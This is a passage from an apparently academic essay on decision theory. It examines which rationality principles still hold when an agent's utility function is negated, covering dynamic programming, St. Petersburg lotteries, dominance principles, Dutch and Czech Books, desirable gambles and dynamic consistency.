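Both proofs discard the rewards after some stage n, but they need those rewards to have opposite signs. For a positive problem, Ross compares a policy f that passes the first test with using any other policy for n stages and then switching to f. Switching never does better than using f from the start, and the rewards after the switch cannot be negative, so f earns at least as much as the other policy earns in its first n stages. Letting n grow proves the result. For a negative problem, he considers using a policy that passes the second test for n stages and then switching to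 a nearly optimal policy, which gives a nearly optimal total. The rewards after stage n cannot be positive, so the first n stages alone earn at least as much as that total, however large n is.

Strauch's result implies that every negative problem with finitely many actions in each state has an optimal policy, because one of the actions always achieves the maximum. Negating an agent in a positive problem with finitely many actions in each state therefore always gives an agent with an optimal policy, whether or not the original had one. Semicontinuity explains why. In a positive problem the running total can only rise, and at any given stage it depends only on what the agent has done so far. When plans converge to a limiting plan, some of their reward may move off into the infinite future and be lost, but no new reward can appear. Utility may therefore drop at the limit but cannot jump up.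 In a negative problem the lost rewards are negative, so utility can only jump up. With infinitely many actions, even a negative problem may have no optimal policy. For example, if an agent has to name a positive whole number n and receives a reward of −1/n, no number is best.

Utilities have no natural zero, but when an agent adds up rewards over infinitely many stages, zero is the reward for a stage in which nothing happens, and we cannot move it freely. For example, we can add 1 to −u in the stopping problem, so that stopping at stage n has utility 1/n and never stopping has utility 1. This represents the same preference without negative numbers, but it is not a positive dynamic programming problem. An agent that never stops would have to receive its 1 at some stage. If it received the 1 at the start, it would have to give some of it back on stopping, which is a negative reward. We can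 move zero freely if the agent cares about its average reward per stage, because adding 1 to every reward adds 1 to every average.

Discounting restores a best option in the stopping problem. Suppose that each stage of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. Stopping at stages 3, 4 and 5 is then worth 0.540, 0.547 and 0.525, and stopping at stage 4 is the best option. As stopping is delayed further, its value now shrinks to 0, the value of never stopping, so utility no longer drops at the limit.

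### Nearly optimal policies

If a problem has no best policy, an agent can look for a nearly optimal one. Peerzada (2024), in *Positive Dynamic Programming*, a critique of Blackwell's 1967 paper of the same name, describes an example where even this is difficult for an agent with no memory. At level n, the agent can cash in for 2ⁿ − 1 dollars or toss a fair coin. On heads it goes to level n + 1, and on tails it gets nothing and the game ends.

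From level 1, cashing in immediately gives $1. Planning to cash in at level 2 is worth $1.50, planning to cash in at level 3 is worth $1.75, and so on towards $2. An agent that never cashes in gets nothing. In general, level n has value 2ⁿ, which no policy achieves.

A policy is stationary if it depends only on the current level. A stationary policy either never cashes in or cashes in at some level, where it gets exactly a dollar less than the level's value. So no stationary policy comes within 50 cents of the value at every level. Donald Ornstein proved that with countably many states and finite values, for any chosen percentage, some stationary policy comes within that percentage of the value in every state. Here, cashing in at level 7 and above achieves at least 127/128 of the value at every level. For the negated agent, the stationary policy of never cashing in is exactly optimal.

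The original agent also does not need memory when a best policy exists. According to Orkin (1974), in *On Stationary Policies*, Blackwell showed that a positive problem with countably many states and an optimal policy has an optimal stationary policy.

Many problems have a best policy for both agents. In one of Ross's casino games, a gambler keeps betting whole dollars, winning each bet with probability p, until they reach a target or go broke. Timid play means always betting $1, and bold play means betting everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Suppose the gambler has $2 and the target is $4. If p = 0.4, bold play succeeds 40% of the time and timid play about 31%. If p = 0.6, the figures are 60% and 69%. Ross reports that bold play is the best policy and timid play the worst when p is below 1/2, assuming nobody bets more than they need to reach the target, and that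 the reverse holds when p is above 1/2. A gambler who wants to go broke should therefore play timidly when p is below 1/2 and boldly when it is above.

### Lotteries better than all their prizes

In the cases so far, there was no best option because of the menu. Utilities without an upper limit also cause problems within a single lottery. The best-known example is the St. Petersburg paradox, named after the journal of the St Petersburg academy, where Daniel Bernoulli published his paper on it in the eighteenth century (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The St. Petersburg Paradox*). Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player receives $2 if the first heads comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on.

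Russell and Isaacs imagine Lin, who values each extra dollar equally. If the game stopped after n tosses and paid nothing when they all landed tails, it would be worth n dollars to her, since each toss adds one dollar of expected value (1/2 × 2, 1/4 × 4 and so on). The full game is better than every shortened version, so she values it above any finite sum, and therefore above every prize it could pay. But because the game is certain to pay only a finite sum, any outcome worth more than every finite sum would be better for her than the game. So no outcome is exactly as good as the game.

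Reversing Lin's preferences makes the ticket worse than each of its prizes. The same happens if she still prefers more money but has to pay out the prizes. Russell and Isaacs call a lottery improper if it is better than all its possible outcomes or worse than all of them, so a lottery that is improper for one agent is also improper for an agent with the reverse preferences.

They argue that a rational agent has no improper lotteries, because these violate Countable Independence, an infinite version of independence. Take two lists of lotteries, X₁, X₂, … and Y₁, Y₂, …, and mix each list using the same probabilities. If every Y is at least as good as the corresponding X, the axiom requires the mixture of Ys to be at least as good as the mixture of Xs, and strictly better if some Y with positive probability is strictly better. Negating the utility function exchanges the roles of the two lists,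 so the axiom still holds. To see how an improper lottery violates it, suppose X is better than each of its outcomes. X is a mixture of those outcomes, and also a mixture of infinitely many copies of itself with the same probabilities. Each copy is better than the corresponding outcome, so X would have to be better than itself.

This costs Lin money. She has one ticket, A, and someone across town offers to swap it for a similar ticket, B, and to add $100. The taxi costs $50, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that B has paid $16. Since she values A above any finite sum, she refuses the $116 and goes home with A and $50 less. She would have refused no matter what B had paid, so she could have foreseen this and stayed at home.

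To exploit an agent with the reversed preference, we have to reverse the payments and have the agent learn the result of its own ticket, A, instead of B's. This agent considers an unresolved ticket worse than any known sum, so learning B's result would make it want to trade. Suppose it sets out to swap A for B, expecting to gain an unwelcome $50 from the journey and lose $100 in the trade. On the way it learns that A has paid $16. It now prefers the $16 to an unresolved ticket, so it keeps A and ends up with $50 that it did not want.

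### Limits on utility

Requiring utility to have both an upper and a lower limit would prevent all this, and the requirement is sign-invariant. Requiring only one of the limits is not sign-invariant, because if u has an upper limit, −u has a lower one. Suppose an agent's utility is the amount of money it has, which can be zero but not negative. Some lotteries are then better than all their prizes, but none is worse than all of them. Negating the function reverses this. So a theory that ruled out only lotteries that are better than all their prizes would exclude this agent but allow an agent with the negated function.

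Russell and Isaacs call Y at least twice as good as X, relative to some worse option Z, if a fair coin toss between Y and Z is at least as good as X. Their condition, Limitedness, is that no infinite sequence of lotteries keeps at least doubling in this way. Although it is worded in terms of options getting better, Limitedness also excludes sequences that keep getting twice as bad, because it applies to lotteries as well as outcomes.

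Utilities that fall without limit also violate Limitedness. Suppose there are outcomes with utilities −4, −16, −64 and so on, and one with utility 0. Let Z be the lottery that gives the outcome with utility −4ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ, for each n = 1, 2, 3, …. Let Xₙ be the same lottery with the −4ⁿ outcome replaced by the one with utility 0, which improves it by 4ⁿ/2ⁿ = 2ⁿ. X₂ then improves on Z by twice as much as X₁ does, X₃ by twice as much as X₂, and so on without end.

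Limitedness permits infinite differences in value, such as Maggie's preference for the aquarium. Russell and Isaacs show that a complete and transitive preference satisfies Countable Independence exactly when we can represent each outcome by a list of numbers between −1 and 1, possibly infinitely long, and compare lotteries by the first entry whose averages differ. An agent can therefore care infinitely more about today's happiness than tomorrow's, infinitely more about tomorrow's than the next day's, and so on. It cannot care infinitely more about each day than about the day before, because then no day would be the most important and no entry could come first. Negating all the numbers doesn't change the order of importance, so the reversed agent dislikes happiness but still cares most about today's.

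*Utility need not be bounded*, a forum post, points out that most standard axiom systems imply that utility is bounded, and attributes this to how they treat infinite games. It modifies Savage's axioms to allow unbounded utilities. Savage's original seven postulates are sign-invariant, with P7 containing a half for each direction, so −u satisfies them whenever u does. If they impose an upper bound on every such function, they also impose a lower one, because an upper bound on −u gives a lower bound on u.

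Whether rationality requires such limits is a harder question. Russell and Isaacs quote Vann McGee's objection that, with a limit, you would give up a thousand years of happiness starting at some distant date for a Snickers bar today. They also discuss a Methuselah who says he would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance of extra years of life, however small, if the number of years were large enough. His preferences seem reasonable, but they lead to the same problem as Lin's. Russell and Isaacs say they are unsure what to think, and they find the objection most troubling when it concerns saving large numbers of people from harm.

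McGee's objection has a counterpart for misery. If utility has a lower limit, you must be willing to accept a thousand years of misery, starting at some future date, to get the Snickers bar now. Someone could find this more absurd than the original and reject the limit only for bad outcomes. But then they would be relying on a view about happiness and misery, because the argument from Countable Independence applies equally to both.

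### When the best option is hard to find

An agent may have a best option and be unable to find it. Suppose an agent wants to drive from one town to another by the shortest route, so that u is minus the distance. The negated agent wants the longest route. If it could drive in circles, it would have no best option, because it could always add another lap. But if neither agent may visit a town twice, there are finitely many routes, so each agent has a best one.

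The original agent can find its route quickly with Edsger Dijkstra's 1959 method. The agent repeatedly picks the nearest town whose distance is not yet final, marks that distance as final, and checks whether going through that town shortens the route to its neighbours. No other route to the town can be shorter, because it would pass through a town at least as far away, and driving further never reduces the total. The rule against visiting a town twice makes no difference, since removing a loop never makes a route longer.

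Neither fact helps the negated agent. Driving further may add to its total, so it cannot settle any town early, and the rule against repeat visits now excludes routes it would otherwise choose. Its problem is NP-hard, which means a fast method for solving it on every map would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. If every road has a length of 1, finding the longest route also determines whether any route visits every town exactly once, which is a well-known hard problem. With 20 towns between the start and the destination and roads joining every pair, there are more than 6 billion billion possible routes, while Dijkstra's method needs only a few hundred comparisons to find the shortest.

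So an agent with limited computing power may be able to maximize u but not −u. The negated agent's preferences are still coherent. It can compare any two routes by adding up their lengths, and its ranking satisfies every axiom that the original ranking does. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so the agent may do well on the maps it actually encounters. On a road network that never lets a driver return to the same town, the longest route is as easy to find as the shortest. If the original agent had wanted the longest route, negation would have made its problem easier.

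### Whether rationality requires a best option

People often sum up rational choice as always choosing a best option, one at least as good as every alternative. The owner of EverBetter Wine cannot do this. One response is that the requirement still applies, so she acts irrationally whatever she does. On any day she might drink the wine, she has a decisive reason to wait, because waiting another day would certainly be better. If this is right, a requirement of rationality can be impossible for an agent to satisfy but possible for its negation, since the negated owner can comply by leaving the bottle unopened. Which of them can comply depends on the menu, because the negated owner could not comply if the wine got worse every day.

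The other response is that rationality requires a best option only when there is one. Russell and Isaacs discuss an argument by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne that supports this response. When there are infinitely many strategies, each may be certain to do worse than some other, and then choosing such a strategy does not seem especially blameworthy. Russell and Isaacs criticize Lin on the narrower grounds that her strategy is certain to do worse than staying at home, and that no strategy is certain to do better than staying at home. The wine's owner has no alternative like staying at home.

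The second response seems better to me as an account of what the owner ought to do, but it needs a supplement.

If every reason to wait another day were decisive, she would never drink the wine, which is the worst thing she could do. But a rule that requires her to choose a best option only when one exists doesn't restrict her choice when there is none, so it would also let her leave the bottle unopened.

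A natural addition is a rule that, when no option is best, the agent chooses one whose utility is within a small tolerance of the least upper bound. In the stopping problem, an agent with a tolerance of 0.01 can stop at stage 100 or later. The rule applies to both u and −u, although −u already has a best option in that problem. It doesn't help an owner who assigns utility n to drinking the wine on day n, because her utilities have no upper bound. She can still rule out never drinking it, which is worse than every alternative, but her preferences don't single out a day to drink it.

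## Dominance principles and sure-loss tests

The wine's owner can rule out leaving the bottle unopened without using probabilities. Dominance principles extend this kind of reasoning to acts with uncertain results. These principles use words like "better" or "more", and whether a principle still holds when the utility function is negated depends on whose ranking those words refer to.

### Better in every state

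One act statewise dominates another if its consequence is at least as good in every state. The corresponding principle, which Baccelli and Hartmann's rule for P3 applies to finitely many events, is:

If f(s) ≽ g(s) for every state s, then f ≽ g.

Like that rule, a strict version adds that f ≻ g if f's consequence is also strictly better in some non-null event. This is own-ranking dominance, since the agent's own ranking determines which consequences are better. The swap only exchanges the roles of f and g, so both versions are sign-invariant, like P3.

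Fixed-scale dominance requires f ≽ g whenever f pays at least as much money as g in every state. Negating the utility function reverses the agent's preferences but not the comparison of payoffs, which does not depend on what the agent prefers. Suppose f pays €10 if it rains and €5 if it does not, while g pays €5 either way. An agent whose utility u is its wealth prefers f, as the principle requires. An agent with utility −u prefers g and violates it. This second agent still satisfies own-ranking dominance, because it ranks g's result higher than f's if it rains and equal if it does not.

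### Better chances

Statewise dominance does not apply when one act does better in some states and worse in others. Suppose the payoffs of two acts depend on a fair coin toss. The first pays €20 on heads and €10 on tails, and the second pays €5 on heads and €15 on tails. The second pays more on tails, but the first has better chances overall, because it gives equal chances of €10 and €20 rather than of €5 and €15.

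A lottery p first-order stochastically dominates q if, for every outcome x, p gives at least as high a chance as q of an outcome at least as good as x. Under the dominance principle, an agent weakly prefers p to q whenever p dominates q. To prove that the version that uses the agent's own ranking is sign-invariant, assume that there are finitely many outcomes and that p dominates q by the original ranking.

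1. By the reversed ranking, the outcomes at least as good as x are those that the original ranking does not place above x. Their total probability is 1 minus the probability of an outcome originally better than x.
2. If no outcome is originally better than x, that last probability is 0 for both lotteries. Otherwise, let y be the outcome ranked next above x. Being better than x is the same as being at least as good as y, so p gives at least as high a chance of it as q does.
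3. So q gives at least as high a chance as p of an outcome at least as good as x by the reversed ranking. Since x could be any outcome, q dominates p by that ranking.

Reversing a ranking reverses every dominance relation along with every preference, so the dominance principle still holds. For some agents, such as those with rank-dependent utility, negating the utility function does not exactly reverse their preferences, but they still satisfy the principle. The rank-dependent formula gives each improvement in outcome a weight that rises with the probability of achieving it, so raising the chances of better outcomes never lowers a lottery's value, whichever outcomes count as better.

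The fixed-scale version replaces "an outcome at least as good as x" with "at least x euros". An agent whose utility equals its wealth satisfies this version, but an agent with the negated utility function violates it by preferring a certain €5 to a certain €10.

Researchers sometimes have to guess which version applies. *Event Valence and Subjective Probability* (Brandenburger, Ghirardato et al., 2024) discusses evidence that some applicants to schools and colleges choose dominated strategies. An applicant may, for example, rank a place with a fellowship below the same place without one, even though the admissions system never rewards misreporting preferences. This strategy is dominated if the applicant wants the fellowship, but it reports their preferences correctly if they would rather not have it.

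Second-order stochastic dominance also depends on how widely the payoffs are spread. A monetary lottery p dominates q in the second order if, for every target t, p's average shortfall below t is no greater than q's. For example, a certain €50 dominates a fair toss between €0 and €100, and with a target of €60 their average shortfalls are €10 and €30. An agent whose utility u equals wealth always weakly prefers the dominating lottery, but an agent with utility −u does not, since it prefers a certain €40 to a certain €50.

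An own-ranking version of the principle has to measure shortfalls in the agent's own utility, because a ranking of outcomes does not show how far apart they are. Every expected-utility maximizer satisfies this version, whether its utility function is u or −u, because a lottery with no greater shortfall at any target has at least as high an average utility. For agents that do not maximize expected utility, the principle can hold for a preference and fail for its reverse. The cautious agent with r(p) = p² satisfies it, and prefers a certain utility of 50 to a fair toss between 0 and 100. The reversed preference violates it by ranking the toss higher, since the toss has the same average utility and a wider spread, even after the utilities are negated.

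### Negating utility in only some states

Economists often use the term "monotonicity" for statewise own-ranking dominance. Like P3, it generally fails if we negate the utility function in only some states. Sports fans may be a real example of this.

Brandenburger and colleagues report a 2018 experiment by Carey Morewedge and others. Supporters of a team turned down a free bet that paid $20 if their team lost, preferring a certain $0. They typically accepted the bet when it was on another team losing, even if that team was equally likely to lose. If the fans would rather have $20 than nothing, refusing the bet violates monotonicity, because the bet pays $20 if their team loses and otherwise leaves them with the same $0 as refusing.

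The following example shows how partial negation could lead to this. A fan thinks the team has a 60% chance of winning, and each dollar has utility 1 for the fan if the team wins and −1 if it loses. The next table compares this fan with agents for whom the utility of a dollar has the same sign in both states.

| Act | u in both states | −u in both states | −u only if the team loses |
|---|---|---|---|
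| $20 whatever happens | 20 | −20 | 4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $20 only if the team loses | 8 | −8 | −8 |

The first agent likes $20 and accepts the bet, while the second dislikes $20 and refuses it. Both satisfy monotonicity. The third violates it, because it prefers a certain $20 to nothing but refuses the chance to have $20 instead of nothing if the team loses.

Brandenburger and colleagues replace monotonicity with a weaker axiom, Indifference Substitution. If the agent is indifferent between the consequences of f and g in every state, it must be indifferent between f and g. This axiom involves only indifference, so it is sign-invariant. Together with independence, Archimedean continuity and a complete, transitive ranking that does not rank everything equally, it implies that the agent maximizes expected utility with signed probabilities, which add up to 1 but can individually be negative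 or greater than 1. With monotonicity in place of Indifference Substitution, the probabilities would be ordinary.

Under the table's assumptions, an act that pays w dollars after a win and l dollars after a loss has value 0.6w − 0.4l to the fan. Dividing this by 0.2 leaves the fan's preferences unchanged and gives 3w − 2l. So the fan behaves like someone who values each dollar at 1 and assigns signed probabilities of 3 to a win and −2 to a loss.

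If the fan thought a win and a loss equally likely, the value would be 0.5w − 0.5l. Every certain amount would be worth 0, so the fan would be indifferent between $20 and nothing but would strictly prefer nothing to $20 after a loss. This violates even Indifference Substitution, and no signed probabilities that add up to 1 can represent it. Full negation never causes this problem because it replaces u with −u and keeps the same signed probabilities, just as it keeps the ordinary probabilities in Savage's theory.

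In this model, a signed probability is the sum of an ordinary probability and a "valence", which is positive for states that attract the agent and negative for states that repel it. Our fan's −2 for a loss could be a probability of 0.4 plus a valence of −2.4, but infinitely many other divisions fit the fan's bets equally well. Brandenburger and colleagues favour the one that departs least from ordinary probability. In this example, it assigns probability 1 to a win, which seems a poor description of someone who admits that the team might lose and does not want to profit from a loss.

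A simpler explanation of the experiment is that betting against one's team feels disloyal. On this view, "$20 after betting against my team" is a different consequence from "$20", so fans who refuse the bet need not violate monotonicity. The two explanations make different predictions about larger prizes. If disloyalty feels equally bad whatever the prize, a large enough prize should outweigh it, whereas if each dollar has negative utility after a loss, a larger prize only makes the bet worse. Brandenburger and colleagues note that Morewedge's fans became more willing to accept the bet as the prize rose above $20, and that their own theory cannot reproduce this. So the fans probably did not have a negated utility for money when their team lost, although the model shows what would follow if they did.

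### Dutch Books and Czech Books

Someone who accepts a set of bets that is certain to leave them worse off has chosen a dominated option, since they could have refused all of the bets. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch Book, while a money pump produces a sure loss through trades. Philosophers use Dutch Books to argue that an agent's degrees of belief, or credences, should obey the axioms of probability. These require that no credence is negative, that a tautology has credence 1, and that when A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and in B.

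The argument goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay. It assumes that an agent with credence q in a proposition regards $q as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true, and is willing to buy or sell at that price. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it will not. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket on each. Together the tickets cost $1.20, and exactly one pays $1, so the person loses 20 cents whatever the weather.

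By the Dutch Book theorem, any set of credences that violates the axioms allows a book like this. John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that credences that satisfy the axioms allow no such book. Hájek explains in *Dutch Book Arguments* that the argument needs the converse too, because if people who obeyed the axioms were also exposed to sure losses, that exposure would be no reason to obey them.

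The person with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 is equally willing to sell the two tickets. They would then collect $1.20 and pay out $1, for a sure gain of 20 cents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes Hájek's "Czech Book" argument, which uses such gains to conclude that one ought to violate the axioms. Any Dutch Book becomes a Czech Book when the agent and the bookie swap places. So if all bets are at fair prices, anyone who violates the axioms is open to both sure gains and sure losses, and anyone who satisfies them is open to neither. If the losses are a reason to obey the axioms, the gains seem to be an equally good reason to violate them.

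If an agent's utility is minus the number of dollars it has, buying a ticket on rain at price x changes its expected wealth by q − x dollars and its expected utility by x − q. The agent is indifferent at x = q, so its fair price is still its credence. But it wants to buy at prices above q and sell at prices below q, which is the opposite of what an agent that likes money does.

With credences of 0.6 and 0.6, this agent will also trade either ticket at 60 cents. Buying both leaves it 20 cents poorer, which is a sure gain by its own standards, and selling both is a sure loss. Hájek's proof of the theorem gives a way to take money from an agent for each axiom it violates, and swapping buying with selling gives a way to force money on it:

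| Violation | Trades that certainly lose money | Trades that certainly gain money |
|---|---|---|
| A ticket has a negative price | sell it | buy it |
| A ticket on a tautology is priced below $1 | sell it | buy it |
| A ticket on a tautology is priced above $1 | buy it | sell it |
| A ticket on "A or B" costs more than separate tickets on A and on B | buy the joint ticket and sell the separate ones | sell the joint ticket and buy the separate ones |

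The middle column lists Dutch Books against an agent that wants money and Czech Books for one that does not. The last column reverses these roles, so the Dutch Book theorem for −u is the Czech Book theorem for u.

### Fair or favourable bets

Hájek's repair is to assume that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. This removes the symmetry between the two arguments, and the added assumption seems minor because people obviously accept bets that are better than fair.

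Suppose someone's credences obey the axioms, with 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain, and a bookie offers to buy a ticket on each for 60 cents. Selling the ticket on rain is fair, and selling the other is favourable because the person considers it worth only 40 cents. They sell both and make a sure 20 cents, which is the Czech Book that was supposed to reward people for breaking the axioms. But if the bookie offers to sell them both tickets at 60 cents each, they refuse the ticket on no rain and avoid the Dutch Book.

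An agent whose credences obey the axioms cannot incur a sure loss by taking finitely many fair or favourable bets. Each bet has an expected value of at least zero, so their sum does too, whereas a set of bets certain to lose would have a negative expected value. Agents that violate the axioms can still suffer sure losses, because they accept the fair bets in the original Dutch Books. Both groups can accept bets that guarantee a gain, so only sure losses distinguish them.

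A bet is favourable to an agent if it has positive expected utility under that agent's own utility function. For the agent that dislikes money, buying a ticket is favourable if the ticket costs more than its average payoff. The next table shows each agent's response to the bookie's two offers.

| Agent | Buy both tickets for $1.20 | Sell both tickets for $1.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wants money, credences 0.6 and 0.6 | accepts a sure loss | accepts a sure gain |
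| Wants money, credences 0.6 and 0.4 | refuses to buy the ticket on no rain | accepts a sure gain |
| Dislikes money, credences 0.6 and 0.6 | accepts a sure gain | accepts a sure loss |
| Dislikes money, credences 0.6 and 0.4 | accepts a sure gain | refuses to sell the ticket on no rain |

Only the two agents that violate the axioms accept what they consider a sure loss. Hájek's repaired argument therefore gives an agent with −u the same reason to obey the axioms as an agent with u. If "favourable" instead meant "likely to make money on average", the argument would assume a fixed scale. The agent in the last row would then have to sell both tickets and accept what it considers a sure loss, even though its credences satisfy the axioms.

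The argument has other weaknesses, but they apply equally to u and −u. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one of them, Brian Hedden's objection that the usual way of valuing a bet assumes that the credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. Suppose the person with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain uses both to work out the expected net payoff of a ticket on rain at price x. The result is 0.6(1 − x) − 0.6x, which is zero when x is 0.5. They would also value the ticket on no rain at 50 cents, so the two tickets would together cost $1 and pay $1, with no sure loss. An agent with −u that calculates this way gets the same price.

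Another weakness is that the argument adds up the values of separate bets. Someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but refuse both together, since losing both would mean walking home. Reversing this person's preferences produces someone who would refuse either bet alone but accept the pair. In both cases, the value of the pair differs from the sum of the two bets' values. Measuring the payoffs in utility instead of money helps only if the utilities of the bets are additive.

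Adding up values is especially doubtful with infinitely many bets. Hájek describes a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve wants above all to stay in the Garden, and after that to eat as many pieces as she can, but she will be expelled if she eats infinitely many. Eating any given piece is better than leaving it, whatever she does with the others, yet eating them all is worse than eating none. If her preferences are reversed, leaving any given piece is better than eating it, yet leaving them all is worse than eating them all.

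An agent that violates the axioms can also avoid losses by refusing to bet, so many philosophers take the Dutch Book to illustrate an inconsistency, and they read Ramsey this way. He wrote that such a person's choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". The two tickets together are worth exactly $1 in every state, but someone with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 values a dollar at $1 when it comes as a banknote and at $1.20 when it comes as two tickets. Negation turns these values into −1 and −1.20, which are just as inconsistent. This is the most convincing form of the argument, because it does not depend on anyone gaining or losing. But it does not cover every violation of the axioms, since a person who is less than certain of a mathematical theorem need not value any option in two ways.

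The imaginary sports fan is also open to a Dutch Book. With a signed probability of 3 for a win, the fan will pay $2.99 for a ticket that pays $1 if the team wins, and will lose at least $1.99. Brandenburger and colleagues reply that the fan's attitude might change after one such bet, and that the loss seems bad only to an outsider, because the fan gains something other than money from betting on the team. The first reply does not help, because a single bet already guarantees a loss. The second works only if the fan's gain counts as one of the bet's consequences, in which case the bet was not a sure loss and the fan has not violated monotonicity.

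### Axioms that require accepting gains

Some theories do put a fixed scale into the axioms themselves. Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability starts from the set of gambles that an agent accepts. A gamble assigns a positive or negative payoff to each state. De Cooman and Hermans (2008), in *Imprecise probability trees*, list four requirements that a rational agent's set must satisfy:

- Avoiding partial loss: it contains no gamble that pays a negative amount in some state and never pays a positive one.
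- Accepting partial gain: it contains every gamble that never pays a negative amount.
- Combination: if it contains f and g, it contains f + g.
- Scaling: if it contains f, it contains λf for every number λ that is not negative.

In this kind of theory, we can recover preferences from accepted gambles by subtraction. In *A Desirability-Based Axiomatisation for Coherent Choice Functions* (2018), for example, an agent prefers u to v exactly when it finds u − v desirable. Reversing its preferences therefore replaces every desirable gamble f with −f.

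Combination and scaling still hold after negation, because −f and −g sum to −(f + g), and multiplying −f by λ gives −(λf). The first two requirements fail. The original set contains every sure gain and no sure loss, so the negated set contains every sure loss and no sure gain.

In an example from De Cooman and Hermans, an urn contains red, green and blue balls in unknown proportions, and someone is willing to pay up to 25 cents for a $1 ticket on any one colour. By the four requirements, they must then be willing to sell a ticket on red for 50 cents or more, because the other two colours are together worth at least 50 cents to them. They need not trade at prices between 25 and 50 cents. If they accept only the trades they must accept, the agent with reversed preferences buys at 50 cents or more, sells at 25 cents or less, and also does not trade in between. As with a single fair price, negation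 leaves the range of prices unchanged but swaps the prices at which the agent buys with those at which it sells.

Whether the first two requirements exclude an agent with −u depends on what the payoffs measure. De Cooman and Hermans express payoffs in units of "some predetermined linear utility scale". If this is the agent's own utility scale, the requirements are a form of own-ranking dominance. An agent that dislikes money then counts a loss of $1 as a payoff of +1 and satisfies all four requirements. *A Desirability-Based Axiomatisation for Coherent Choice Functions* holds that accepting gains follows from the meaning of desirability, which is reasonable on this reading. If the payoffs are amounts of money, accepting gains does not follow from that meaning, and the first two requirements exclude any agent that wants less money.

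Some work in this tradition does use wealth. For example, *Irrelevant and independent natural extension for sets of desirable gambles* (2014) considers a person who knows nothing about how likely the outcomes are, and who prefers a gamble to nothing only if it is sure never to decrease their wealth and might increase it. So even this person prefers more wealth to less.

Miranda and Zaffalon (2022), in *Nonlinear desirability theory*, make the assumption explicit. To allow the Allais choices, they replace combination and scaling with a more general rule for which gambles an agent must accept, given those it already accepts. They summarize their three axioms as the claims that gaining money is desirable, that losing money is undesirable, and that the value of money follows a logically consistent scale. By "money" they mean amounts of whatever goods are under consideration. Combination and scaling,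 which they drop, survive negation, but the two requirements they keep, that gains are desirable and losses undesirable, do not.

One of Miranda and Zaffalon's examples shows what the remaining axioms exclude. The agent accepts every gamble that can gain money and cannot lose any, along with every gamble whose payoffs have positive expected utility. They describe the utility function only as monotone and invertible, with u(0) = 0, and conclude that the agent never accepts a gamble that can only lose. This conclusion holds only if utility increases with money. The function u(x) = −x also fits their description, but it gives every sure loss a positive expected utility, so the agent would accept sure losses as well as sure gains.

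When desirable gambles are compared with logic, gambles that can only gain correspond to tautologies and gambles that can only lose correspond to contradictions. *The logic behind desirable sets of things, and its filter representation* (2023) extends this reasoning from gambles to arbitrary "things", where T₊ is the set of things an agent must always find desirable and T₋ is the set it must never find desirable. The theory of gambles is the special case in which T₊ contains the positive gambles and T₋ the negative ones. Exchanging the two sets gives an equally consistent theory, in which a rational agent must accept every sure loss of money and refuse every sure gain.

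## Dynamic consistency, menus and information

A money pump takes several steps, so whether it works depends on how an agent's later choices fit its earlier plans. Decision theorists represent such sequences of choices with decision trees. The agent chooses the branch at a decision node, a random process determines it at a chance node, and every path ends in an outcome.

In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) lets an agent make a new plan at each node for the part of the tree still ahead. Its planning is dynamically consistent if the new plans always match the first plan for that part. We can also state the condition in terms of preferences. Suppose plans f and g differ only in what the agent does after some node n, which it has a positive chance of reaching. Then the agent must weakly prefer f to g at the start if and only if it does so at n.

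Reversing the agent's preferences at every node exchanges f and g in both halves of this condition, so dynamic consistency is sign-invariant. Reversing them at only some nodes generally breaks the condition, just as negating utility in only some states breaks monotonicity.

### One tree, two agents

Suppose an agent can either take an outcome with utility 4 or toss a fair coin. After heads, it chooses between outcomes with utilities 10 and 1. After tails, it chooses between outcomes with utilities 3 and 0.

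An agent using backward induction predicts its last choices in the decision tree first, then uses those predictions to evaluate its earlier options. Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump relies on this method. He uses the term Decision-Tree Separability for the assumption that lost options do not affect the rationality of a choice. Neither the method nor the assumption requires the agent to like particular outcomes.

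| Node | Agent with u | Agent with −u |
|---|---|---|
| After heads | takes 10 over 1 | takes −1 over −10 |
| After tails | takes 3 over 0 | takes 0 over −3 |
| Start | tosses (6.5 against 4) | tosses (−0.5 against −4) |

Both agents toss the coin, even though they rank the five complete plans in opposite orders, because the best and worst plans both begin with the toss. For the first agent, the plans are worth 6.5, 5, 4, 2 and 0.5. The plan worth 4 is to take the sure outcome, and the other four begin with the toss. Each agent also carries out the plan it would have chosen at the start.

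An agent that has utility u at the start and −u after the toss is dynamically inconsistent. It would like to toss the coin and then take 10 or 3, but after the toss it would take 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5. If it foresees this, it takes the 4. Negating its utilities at every node gives an agent with −u at the start and u afterwards. This agent would like to end up with 1 or 0, but after the toss it would take 10 or 3. At the start, it values that at −6.5 on average and the 4 at −4, so it also prefers the 4.

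### From consistent behaviour to independence

Hammond derives the independence axiom from how an agent behaves in decision trees. His behaviour rule accepts at least one branch at every decision node of every finite tree. In each tree, and in each subtree that starts at a later node, the rule must lead to exactly the results the agent would choose directly from all those available there.

To get independence, take a tree with one chance node followed by one decision:

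1. With probability λ, the agent reaches a node where it chooses between lotteries A and B. Otherwise, it gets C.
2. At that node, the available results are A and B. At the start, they are λA + (1 − λ)C and λB + (1 − λ)C.
3. The tree contains only one decision, so accepting A at the node is the same as accepting the mixture with A at the start.
4. Accepting A at the node means that A ≽ B. Accepting the mixture with A at the start means that λA + (1 − λ)C ≽ λB + (1 − λ)C. Each of these preferences therefore holds if and only if the other does.

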